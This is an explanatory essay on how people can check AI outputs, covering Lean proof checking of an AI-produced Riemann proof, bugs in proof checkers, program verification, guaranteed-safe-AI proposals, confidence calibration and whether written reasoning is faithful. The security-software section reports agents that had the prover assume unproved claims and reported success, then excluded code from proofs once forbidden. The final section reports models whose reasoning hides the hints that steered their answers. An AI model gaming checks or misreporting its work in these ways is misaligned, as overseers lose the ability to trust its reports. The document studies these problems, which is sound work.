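The last condition is that each step of the proof is valid. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code could in theory tamper with the result. The testers therefore exported the proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes, which cannot run anything, and gave it to several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A checker called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Because the checkers agreed, it is very unlikely that a bug in one of them let a false step through.

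The communities' statement lists Lean's own checker among those that had accepted the exported file. Maier reported a day later that the checker was still running on that file, although it had already accepted all 175,187 files one by one. Whether that run finished soon stopped mattering, because on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter proof of exactly the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers in a full comparator run accepted the shorter proof the next day.

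Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with help from Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose proof they were checking. An agent can misreport a result, but the two researchers published their logs and methods, and others repeated the main checks.

### What "checked in Lean" can leave out

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

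Buzzard points out that these three papers came without Lean code. Only about 45% of the 722 had any. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI described the code only as accompanying the papers and never claimed that it proved every main theorem. But a reader who saw a Lean file attached to a paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

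For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically checked the four conditions when Buzzard wrote in November. He had no reason to think any would fail.

Lean code can also prove the right theorem without confirming the written argument it is meant to formalize. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a correct proof instead. Lean's approval of that proof was good evidence for the theorem but did not support the argument they had supplied.

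The same mismatch appears in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the paper's intermediate results limits the size of a certain function using information about four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five. The paper therefore claims slightly more than Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong. The difference doesn't matter to someone who needs only the final theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the intermediate result would have to check it separately.

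They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works for everything, but it does not rule out a careful translation of one paper. Alpöge avoided the difficulty by publishing no paper, so there was no written argument that the Lean code had to match.

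### Bugs in the proof checkers

Proof checkers are themselves programs, and in the summer of 2026 people began using AI models to find faults in them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

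Lean accepted the disproof only because its proof checker, called the kernel, failed to examine one part of certain complicated definitions. The same gap allowed a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition and from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026).

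The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did not share Lean's bug but had an unrelated one that its developers had just fixed. Lean's checker did not examine the faulty expression, and the old nanoda examined it but failed to reject it. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, multiplying the individual failure rates would badly underestimate the risk that both checkers fail, here because a proof built to deceive can exploit a different weakness in each.

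Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thought the episode counted against the whole practice of rechecking proofs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, De Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's checker, and that nanoda caught all of them. That partly answers Paulson, although the researcher was looking for faults and nobody had put forward a false proof that relied on them. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) list two bugs that could let a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

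A fault elsewhere in Lean can mislead people too. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem to mark it as proved. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) made them appear beside a nonsensical proof by exploiting a bug in the code that cuts up text. The bug was still present in Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This is a good reason to run other checkers on an exported file.

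The developers' main reply was to build proof checkers that come with a proof of their soundness. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) acknowledges a remaining risk in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in the surrounding software would have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

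This is somewhat circular, because con-leche was built in response to bugs in Lean's official checker, and that same checker checked the proof about con-leche. But this is one fixed proof, which other checkers can also examine, and a bug would matter only if the proof depended on it.

So far, the danger from AI systems that cheat seems mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Nevertheless, *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends comparator for both.

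### What a layperson can do

Computers can verify three of the four conditions by compiling the code, comparing two formal statements and checking every step. They can't verify the fourth, that the formal statement means what people think it means, so somebody who knows both Lean and the subject has to read it.

Checking the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes little time, because it is short and Mathlib already contains its definitions. Other statements take much more work. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions behind the statement, and had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct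 is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that accidentally made the list too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and nobody would notice the error without reading the definition.

| Condition | Who or what can settle it | What a layperson can do |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is right | Experts who read it | Find out whether it is Mathlib's own statement, or who else has vouched for it |
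| The library compiles | Lean, on a large computer | Look for reports from people outside the company |
| The code proves that statement | comparator or con-leche | Look for a published result, or ask someone to repeat the comparison |
| The proof is valid | Several up-to-date proof checkers | Look for published logs, or run a checker on a rented computer |

A determined layperson could run a checker herself. Sutherland provides the exported proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, along with the commands to type. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took him under four minutes. She could rent a machine with that much memory and copy in the commands. That would protect her against a false report of the result, but she would still be relying on Sutherland's explanation of what the commands do.

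She gains more from seeing that people with no stake in the result have published the same answer. They can show that they all checked the same proof by publishing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, and she can compare the codes without using any mathematics.

### Models that prove each answer

Most AI systems give answers without proofs. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model to give an answer and then prove it correct to a verifier, a fixed program that people have written for the task. The verifier may send the model questions before accepting or rejecting the answer. It must be sound, meaning that for every input, no model, however capable or deceptive, can convince it of a wrong answer except with some small probability. Freivalds' check meets the same kind of requirement.

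They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, it is 6. A model can prove this by supplying two more integers, −1 and 3, since

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that the model's sum of multiples of 84 and 30 equals 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not pass, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

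Amit and colleagues trained a small language model in two ways, by having it imitate exchanges that the verifier had accepted and by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted its proof. The best version, which also learned from worked intermediate steps, gave a correct answer with an acceptable proof 96% of the time, according to Paper Notes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

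This 96% is far more useful to a user than the X-ray salesman's 97%. The verifier rejects the answer when the self-proving model fails, so the user knows to get another one, whereas a wrong answer from the X-ray program looks like any other. The result is limited, though, because people had computed greatest common divisors reliably for more than two thousand years before AI and already knew how to check them.

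Researchers have tried training verifiers for tasks where nobody can write one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains one model to give answers that another can check, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also uses learned verifiers. This extends the method to more tasks but weakens the guarantee, since a learned verifier may accept a wrong answer on inputs unlike those in its training. Evidence that the verifier is reliable then has to come from testing, with the limits that testing has.

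A person can also act as the verifier by questioning a chatbot before accepting its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most research on verifying model outputs either uses the checking to train a model or assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. People get tired and miss things, so a guarantee proved for a perfect verifier doesn't apply to them.

### Tasks without a check

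Many of the answers people want from AI cannot be checked quickly in this way. When an X-ray program reports a tumour, the radiologist who looks at the marked spot can also be wrong, and a CT scan or biopsy is a new examination with its own costs and errors. A report of no tumour is even harder to confirm, because there is no marked spot to examine.

A forecast can't be checked when it is made, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, even tomorrow's weather won't show whether the figure was right, since a 70% chance of rain also allows for a dry day. Somebody could test the system's general reliability by collecting hundreds of its forecasts and seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days it gave a 70% chance, but that wouldn't verify any one forecast.

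A reader can partly check a summary by looking up each quotation and comparing each claim with the original. This will catch anything the system invented, but to find what it left out, she would have to read the whole document, which she wanted the summary to save her from doing.

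## Proving that a program is correct on every input

A proof that a program is correct covers every answer the program can give, so an engineer has to do the work only once. Without a proof, someone who checks the answers one at a time has to keep checking for as long as she uses the program. Engineers can write such proofs for ordinary software, and AI has recently made this much less work. So far, they can prove only narrow claims about learned models.

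A simple program sorts numbers into ascending order by starting with an empty list and inserting the numbers one by one, placing each in front of the first number larger than it, or at the end if there is none. Ten whole numbers, each stored in 32 binary digits, can form 2³²⁰ different lists, a figure with 97 digits, so testers can try only a tiny share of them. A proof works from the program's method instead. An empty list is in order. If a list is in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterwards, because everything in front of the new number is no larger than it and everything behind it is larger. The list is therefore in order after any number of insertions, whatever the numbers are.

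To turn this argument into a proof that a computer can check, an engineer needs the program, a specification, and a model of the machine, which is a mathematical description of what each instruction does. The model matters because computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. If a program adds 1 to the largest number that fits in the space allotted to it, the result may be an error or a negative number. The finished proof shows that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, provided the real machine behaves as the model describes.

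### What a specification can leave out

"The output is in ascending order" looks like a reasonable specification for sorting. But a program that throws the list away and returns an empty one also satisfies it, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification must add that the output contains exactly the input's items:

for every position i, output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]

for every number v, v appears as often in the output as in the input

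The words "as often" are necessary. If the specification required only that the same numbers appear, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still meet it.

Even the full version doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would satisfy it, but twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion orders. At a billion orders a second, trying them all would take 77 years.

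A proof checker would accept a correct proof that a program meets either the weak specification or the full one, and a company could call the program "formally verified" in both cases. A layperson who can't read the specification therefore doesn't know what the company proved. She can ask for a plain-language version, and ask who, besides the person who wrote that version, has compared it with the formal one.

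### seL4 and Cedar

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believed was the first proof of this kind for the core of a complete, general-purpose operating system. The core, also called seL4, controls what every other program on the computer may do. It had 8,700 lines of code in the language C. The team wrote an abstract description of each operation, then a detailed version with the data structures, then the C code. They proved that each later version does only what the one before it allows. One consequence is that seL4 never crashes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

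Proving seL4 correct took more than 500,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code, according to *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018). Sewell, Myreen and Klein also checked the translated program itself, to address one of the original assumptions, that the compiler translates the C code correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the project still trusts without proof about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, about 1,200 lines that start the system, and the hardware. The proofs also cover only certain configurations. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 doesn't by itself give anyone a verified system.

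Amazon chose a less demanding method for Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may do what in their applications. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean and proved theorems about it. The team separately wrote the program that customers run, in the language Rust, and it is about nine times as long as the model. No proof shows that the program matches the model, so the team runs both on millions of random inputs every day and compares the results.

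The team found 4 bugs through the proofs and 21 more through testing. These counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because each examined different things. One of the 4 was a case where part of the design would have run forever, and the team thinks testing would have struggled to find it. The team found 10 of the 21 by comparing the Rust program with the model, and a proof about the model alone could not have revealed a mistake in the Rust program.

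Some of Cedar's theorems are also unusually easy for a customer to understand. One is that Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it.

### Programs that AI writes and proves

AI models have improved very quickly at writing proofs about programs. VERINA is a set of 189 verification tasks in Lean, and its creators reported a best success rate of 4.9% in 2025. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Fable 5 to prove or disprove the statements in all 189 tasks, and in 597 of 600 tasks from an industrial collection. An earlier generation of models did better in Dafny, where automatic solvers fill in many steps, than in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives their combined success rates as 82.2% in Dafny and 26.8% in Lean.

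Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test. They had AI write Rust programs for programming puzzles, translated the programs into Lean, and had AI write statements about them. Given 30 minutes for each statement, their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 and left nearly all the others undecided. It proved 84.1% of statements about unusual inputs but only 31.0% of explicit contracts. In 2024, the Cedar team had considered several tools for verifying Rust not yet good enough, including the one that translated these programs. That tool still can't handle many ordinary Rust features.

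A high success rate can also hide how little the proofs establish. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny. On a common set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no requirement on their output, so the verifier had checked only things like whether the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9% had a proof that referred to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues don't fault the method, which didn't require more than this, but they object to summarising its results with one number.

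They also built their own system, in which every proof had to refer to a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A weak specification can cause this. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list, a specification that requires only a result of zero or more would let it return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Models write specifications like that one. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification for a task about pairs of numbers with no common factor other than 1. It required only that the two numbers were not both even, so it would accept 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3. Such mistakes can be fairly rare on simple tasks. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 3.7% of specifications were wrong after an AI judge had approved them, and testing them on random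 inputs cut this to 2.6%.

#### Security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a more realistic project at the German company secunet. AI agents wrote and verified most of a 77,700-line collection of security software. The automatic prover established all 49,280 claims it had to check. For one encryption scheme, a person spent about six hours supervising the agents, while similar work had taken a junior developer about six weeks.

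The software still contained defects. In a program for the SSH protocol, which people use to log in to remote computers, an agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. No specification covered their order, so every proof succeeded. The mistake was discovered when the program exchanged messages with OpenSSH, an independent program, and the first encrypted message failed. For most of the collection, including this program, the proofs ruled out only errors such as reading outside the permitted memory. Only a few components, including some standard encryption routines, had proofs that they compute the right result.

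An agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some claims it couldn't prove, then reporting success. After Philipp forbade this, agents excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. A person had to catch both, because excluding code is sometimes legitimate and the prover can't determine when.

#### Missing mathematics

Engineers can prove things about a program only if they or someone else has formalized the mathematics behind it. To prove that one of the QR routines from the GPU contests is always accurate, they would need theorems about how rounding errors build up. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and found that only 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern the accuracy or convergence of numerical methods. Only one of the 7,091 problems in four popular Lean benchmarks, which researchers use to measure progress, involves a numerical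 method.

Fountoulakis and colleagues have started building a library to fill this gap. A bound on the error, once available, covers every matrix that meets its assumptions. AI's record on existing benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how soon it will verify scientific software.

### What researchers can prove about a learned model

Without a full specification of what a pneumothorax looks like, researchers usually prove something more modest about an image classifier. They take one image x, made up of brightness values x₁, x₂ and so on, and ask whether small changes could alter the label f(x). The property, called local robustness, is

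for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f(x′) = f(x)

where ε is the largest change allowed to any value.

There are far too many such images to test, so a verification tool follows ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. At the last layer, the tool checks whether the correct label's score is higher than every other score throughout the calculated ranges. These ranges are often too wide, because simple range arithmetic doesn't account for connections between values. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, this method gives x − x a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. The best tools keep track of some of these connections and split hard cases into smaller ones until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

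In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest between such tools. Most of the networks had fewer than 10 million weights, and the largest had 138 million. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of these problems involved tiny networks, so this success rate doesn't carry over to large ones, such as today's large language models, which have billions of weights.

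The contest also shows that training a network to be provably robust can make it much less accurate. One network, trained to be easy to verify, correctly labelled 83.5% of a set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the photographs, the label was correct and a tool could prove that no change of up to 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255 would alter it. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, correctly labelled only 57.2%, with proofs for 35.5%.

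Verification tools have bugs of their own. In one competition, the tool that finished fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want each tool that reports that a property holds to supply a proof that others can check.

Local robustness doesn't show that a patient's diagnosis is right. A proof about her own X-ray would rule out only the possibility that a little noise had changed the result. If the program wrongly clears her X-ray, the proof would show that it also clears every slightly altered copy. A proof about somebody else's X-ray doesn't help her, because hers differs from it by far more than ε. Small changes in brightness also don't cover the effects of using a different machine or X-raying a patient lying down, which are the changes that lower scores in new hospitals.

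Researchers can state more useful properties when a network's inputs have a clear meaning. For example, one long-standing set of problems uses small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers could write rules for what it should advise across whole ranges of situations.

### The proposal for "guaranteed safe AI"

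Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a system should come with three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can inspect. They argue that tests can't provide this assurance for powerful systems, partly because a system might recognise that it is being tested.

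In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that nobody has a world model good enough for the dangers that matter most. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, Dickson argues, a model would need detailed measurements of a human body and would have to simulate the whole body for years. In 2022, the most advanced researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Some harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph, for example, can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world.

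*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, if a machine overheats at 60 degrees, a model that only shows its temperature will stay below 50 is enough to prove that it won't overheat. Engineers can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler, safer controller when events depart from the model. A proof that the chance of failure is at most 1% would also be useful, even though it doesn't promise zero risk.

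This approach suits machines whose dangers engineers can express as limits on a few physical quantities, but it is much weaker where people are involved. A cautious model of how readers might react to a chatbot's answer would have to allow for almost any reaction, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. Switching to a backup controller, which can stop an overheating machine, also can't recall a message that people have already read.

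Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define in general and suggest defining it separately for each use. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay points out that the proposals include narrow goals, such as a DNA-making machine that provably can't produce certain listed pathogens. This is much closer to ordinary program verification and needs no simulated bodies. But it would not cover any dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list, just as the first specification for sorting did not cover missing numbers.

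### Two older objections

Long before AI could write proofs, philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether proofs could make software trustworthy. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for a proof that a program is correct, because such a proof would be long, dull and of no use for anything else.

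"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) correctly argued that nobody would want to read proofs that programs are correct, but readers have turned out to be unnecessary because software can check the proofs. Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 operating system kernel, could have their proof assistant export its proofs for a small, independent program to check.

The argument still applies to specifications, because no checker can determine whether a specification matches what people want. Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a specification for one company's software may have one reviewer, or none if an AI agent wrote it. Philipp's agents had an official SSH standard to work from, which many people had read, but nobody had translated the relevant part into a form the prover could check.

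James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can show how a program behaves in a mathematical model but never how a physical computer will behave. Verification projects now accept this. seL4's developers note that their proofs don't apply if a cosmic ray changes the computer's memory. Their proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every way information can escape, but they know it omits what an attacker could learn from timing. Ladner and colleagues found the same gap between model and computer in their competition. Many tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so software details can decide whether a borderline counterexample counts.

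A comparison of compilers gives some idea of how much a proof is worth in practice, which Fetzer's argument doesn't settle. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), which seL4's developers point to, used random programs to test widely used compilers and CompCert, which comes with a proof of correctness. Every other compiler had errors in its middle stages, which rework a program to make it faster. About six years of processor time turned up none in those stages of CompCert, and the few bugs found elsewhere in it were outside what its proof covered. Anyone relying on verified software therefore has good reason to ask what the proof assumes, and seL4's developers publish a list of their proof's assumptions, explained for readers without training in verification.

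## What systems tell their users: explanations, confidence and reports of finished work

Most people who use AI have to judge it by what appears on the screen, without a proof or a list of assumptions to read. They see an answer, usually an explanation, and sometimes a confidence percentage. When an agent has done a job for them, they also see a report that the job is finished. Researchers have measured how often these statements are true and whether they help people notice wrong answers.

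### Stated confidence

A system is calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. If only 60% are, the system is overconfident. Calibration is not enough, because a system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet users can't tell from its percentages which answers are wrong. To be useful, confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve, the same measure they used for the sepsis alarm. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

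The widest gap in recent tests between a model's stated confidence and its results comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate the chance for each. They set aside 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled nine.

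Settling nine open conjectures is impressive, and the estimates were still useful for choosing where to start. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. The test was also harsh, because the model chose the problems by its own estimates, which was bound to favour problems where the estimate was too high.

Models do better on questions with known answers. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored each answer by

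(p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given at 90% therefore scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said "25%" would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each averaged 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

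How often a model is right when it states 95% confidence depends on the model, as results from two newer models show. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models answered financial questions from a folder of invented documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. When irrelevant documents were added, 89% of Claude Fable 5's answers in that confidence range were right. The grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller than measured.

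How closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the task. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models checked texts for invented statements. GPT-6 Luna's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, and by 31 points on one type of error. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to guess which answer a teenager had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88% confidence and was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The confidence percentages were a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

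Small models on phones and laptops can be even worse. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model that Apple lets developers build into their apps. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researchers also looked for other signs of error that a user might notice, such as answer length or hedging words. A classifier trained on 15 such features reached an area under the curve of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

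Asking the same question several times worked much better. When Pandey and colleagues discarded every answer that changed between tries, the share of trick questions where the model gave a confident invented answer fell from 75% to 3%. On ordinary questions, the accuracy of the answers they kept rose from 43% to 83%, though fewer answers remained. A user can do the same by hand, starting a new conversation each time. This may help less with the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra kept failing the same questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, so it might repeat its wrong answer.

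### What models know and what people think they know

Many chatbots don't give a percentage for their confidence unless asked, so users judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence users miss as a result. They took each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, without those probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

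GPT-3.5's internal probabilities separated its right answers to multiple-choice questions from its wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.75. People who read its explanations separated them with an area of 0.59. The results for two other models were similar. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. In a second experiment, some explanations from GPT-3.5 were about 115 words long, some were about 34, and some only stated how sure the model was. Across the three models, the area under the curve, which measures how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference too small to be meaningful.

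People responded sensibly to words such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgments became more accurate. Their own answers did not improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

The percentage a model states may not come from its best internal estimate either. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' activations, but the models' stated confidence followed an almost unrelated pattern. Adjusting the activations to align the two made the stated figures more accurate, but users can't make this adjustment themselves, as a developer can.

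### Explanations

An explanation could help a user spot a mistake, or it might only make the answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with help from a chatbot called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

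| What came with the answer | People who accepted a right answer | People who accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but this drop in acceptance of wrong answers was much smaller when an explanation came with the sources.

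Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they rejected the answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they left the sources closed. They still accepted the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time after opening a source, even though the sources in this study were real and mostly accurate.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, compared with 83% when it was consistent). One response put the share of South Americans who live in Brazil at more than two-thirds, then gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. Only three explanations had contradictions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. But people can check whether the numbers in an answer agree with its conclusion without any expertise in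 the subject.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 people judged answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and participants were paid a bonus for each correct judgment. When people saw only the answer, they accepted 54% of the wrong answers. When they also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was right, they accepted 58%. When they saw arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 47%, and they also accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation.

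Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The study also concludes that showing a model's reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures only partly support this. When people saw the reasoning the model wrote before answering, they accepted 75% of right answers, up from 60%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted stayed at 54%. Still, asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer is easy, and the people who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group in the study.

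### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Participants in that study rated the one-sided explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. A different model had written those explanations afterwards, so they couldn't have described how the first model reached its answer. Participants gave the lowest rating to the reasoning that the first model had written itself.

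That reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead made a plausible case for A from the content of the question.

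Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of these tasks it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

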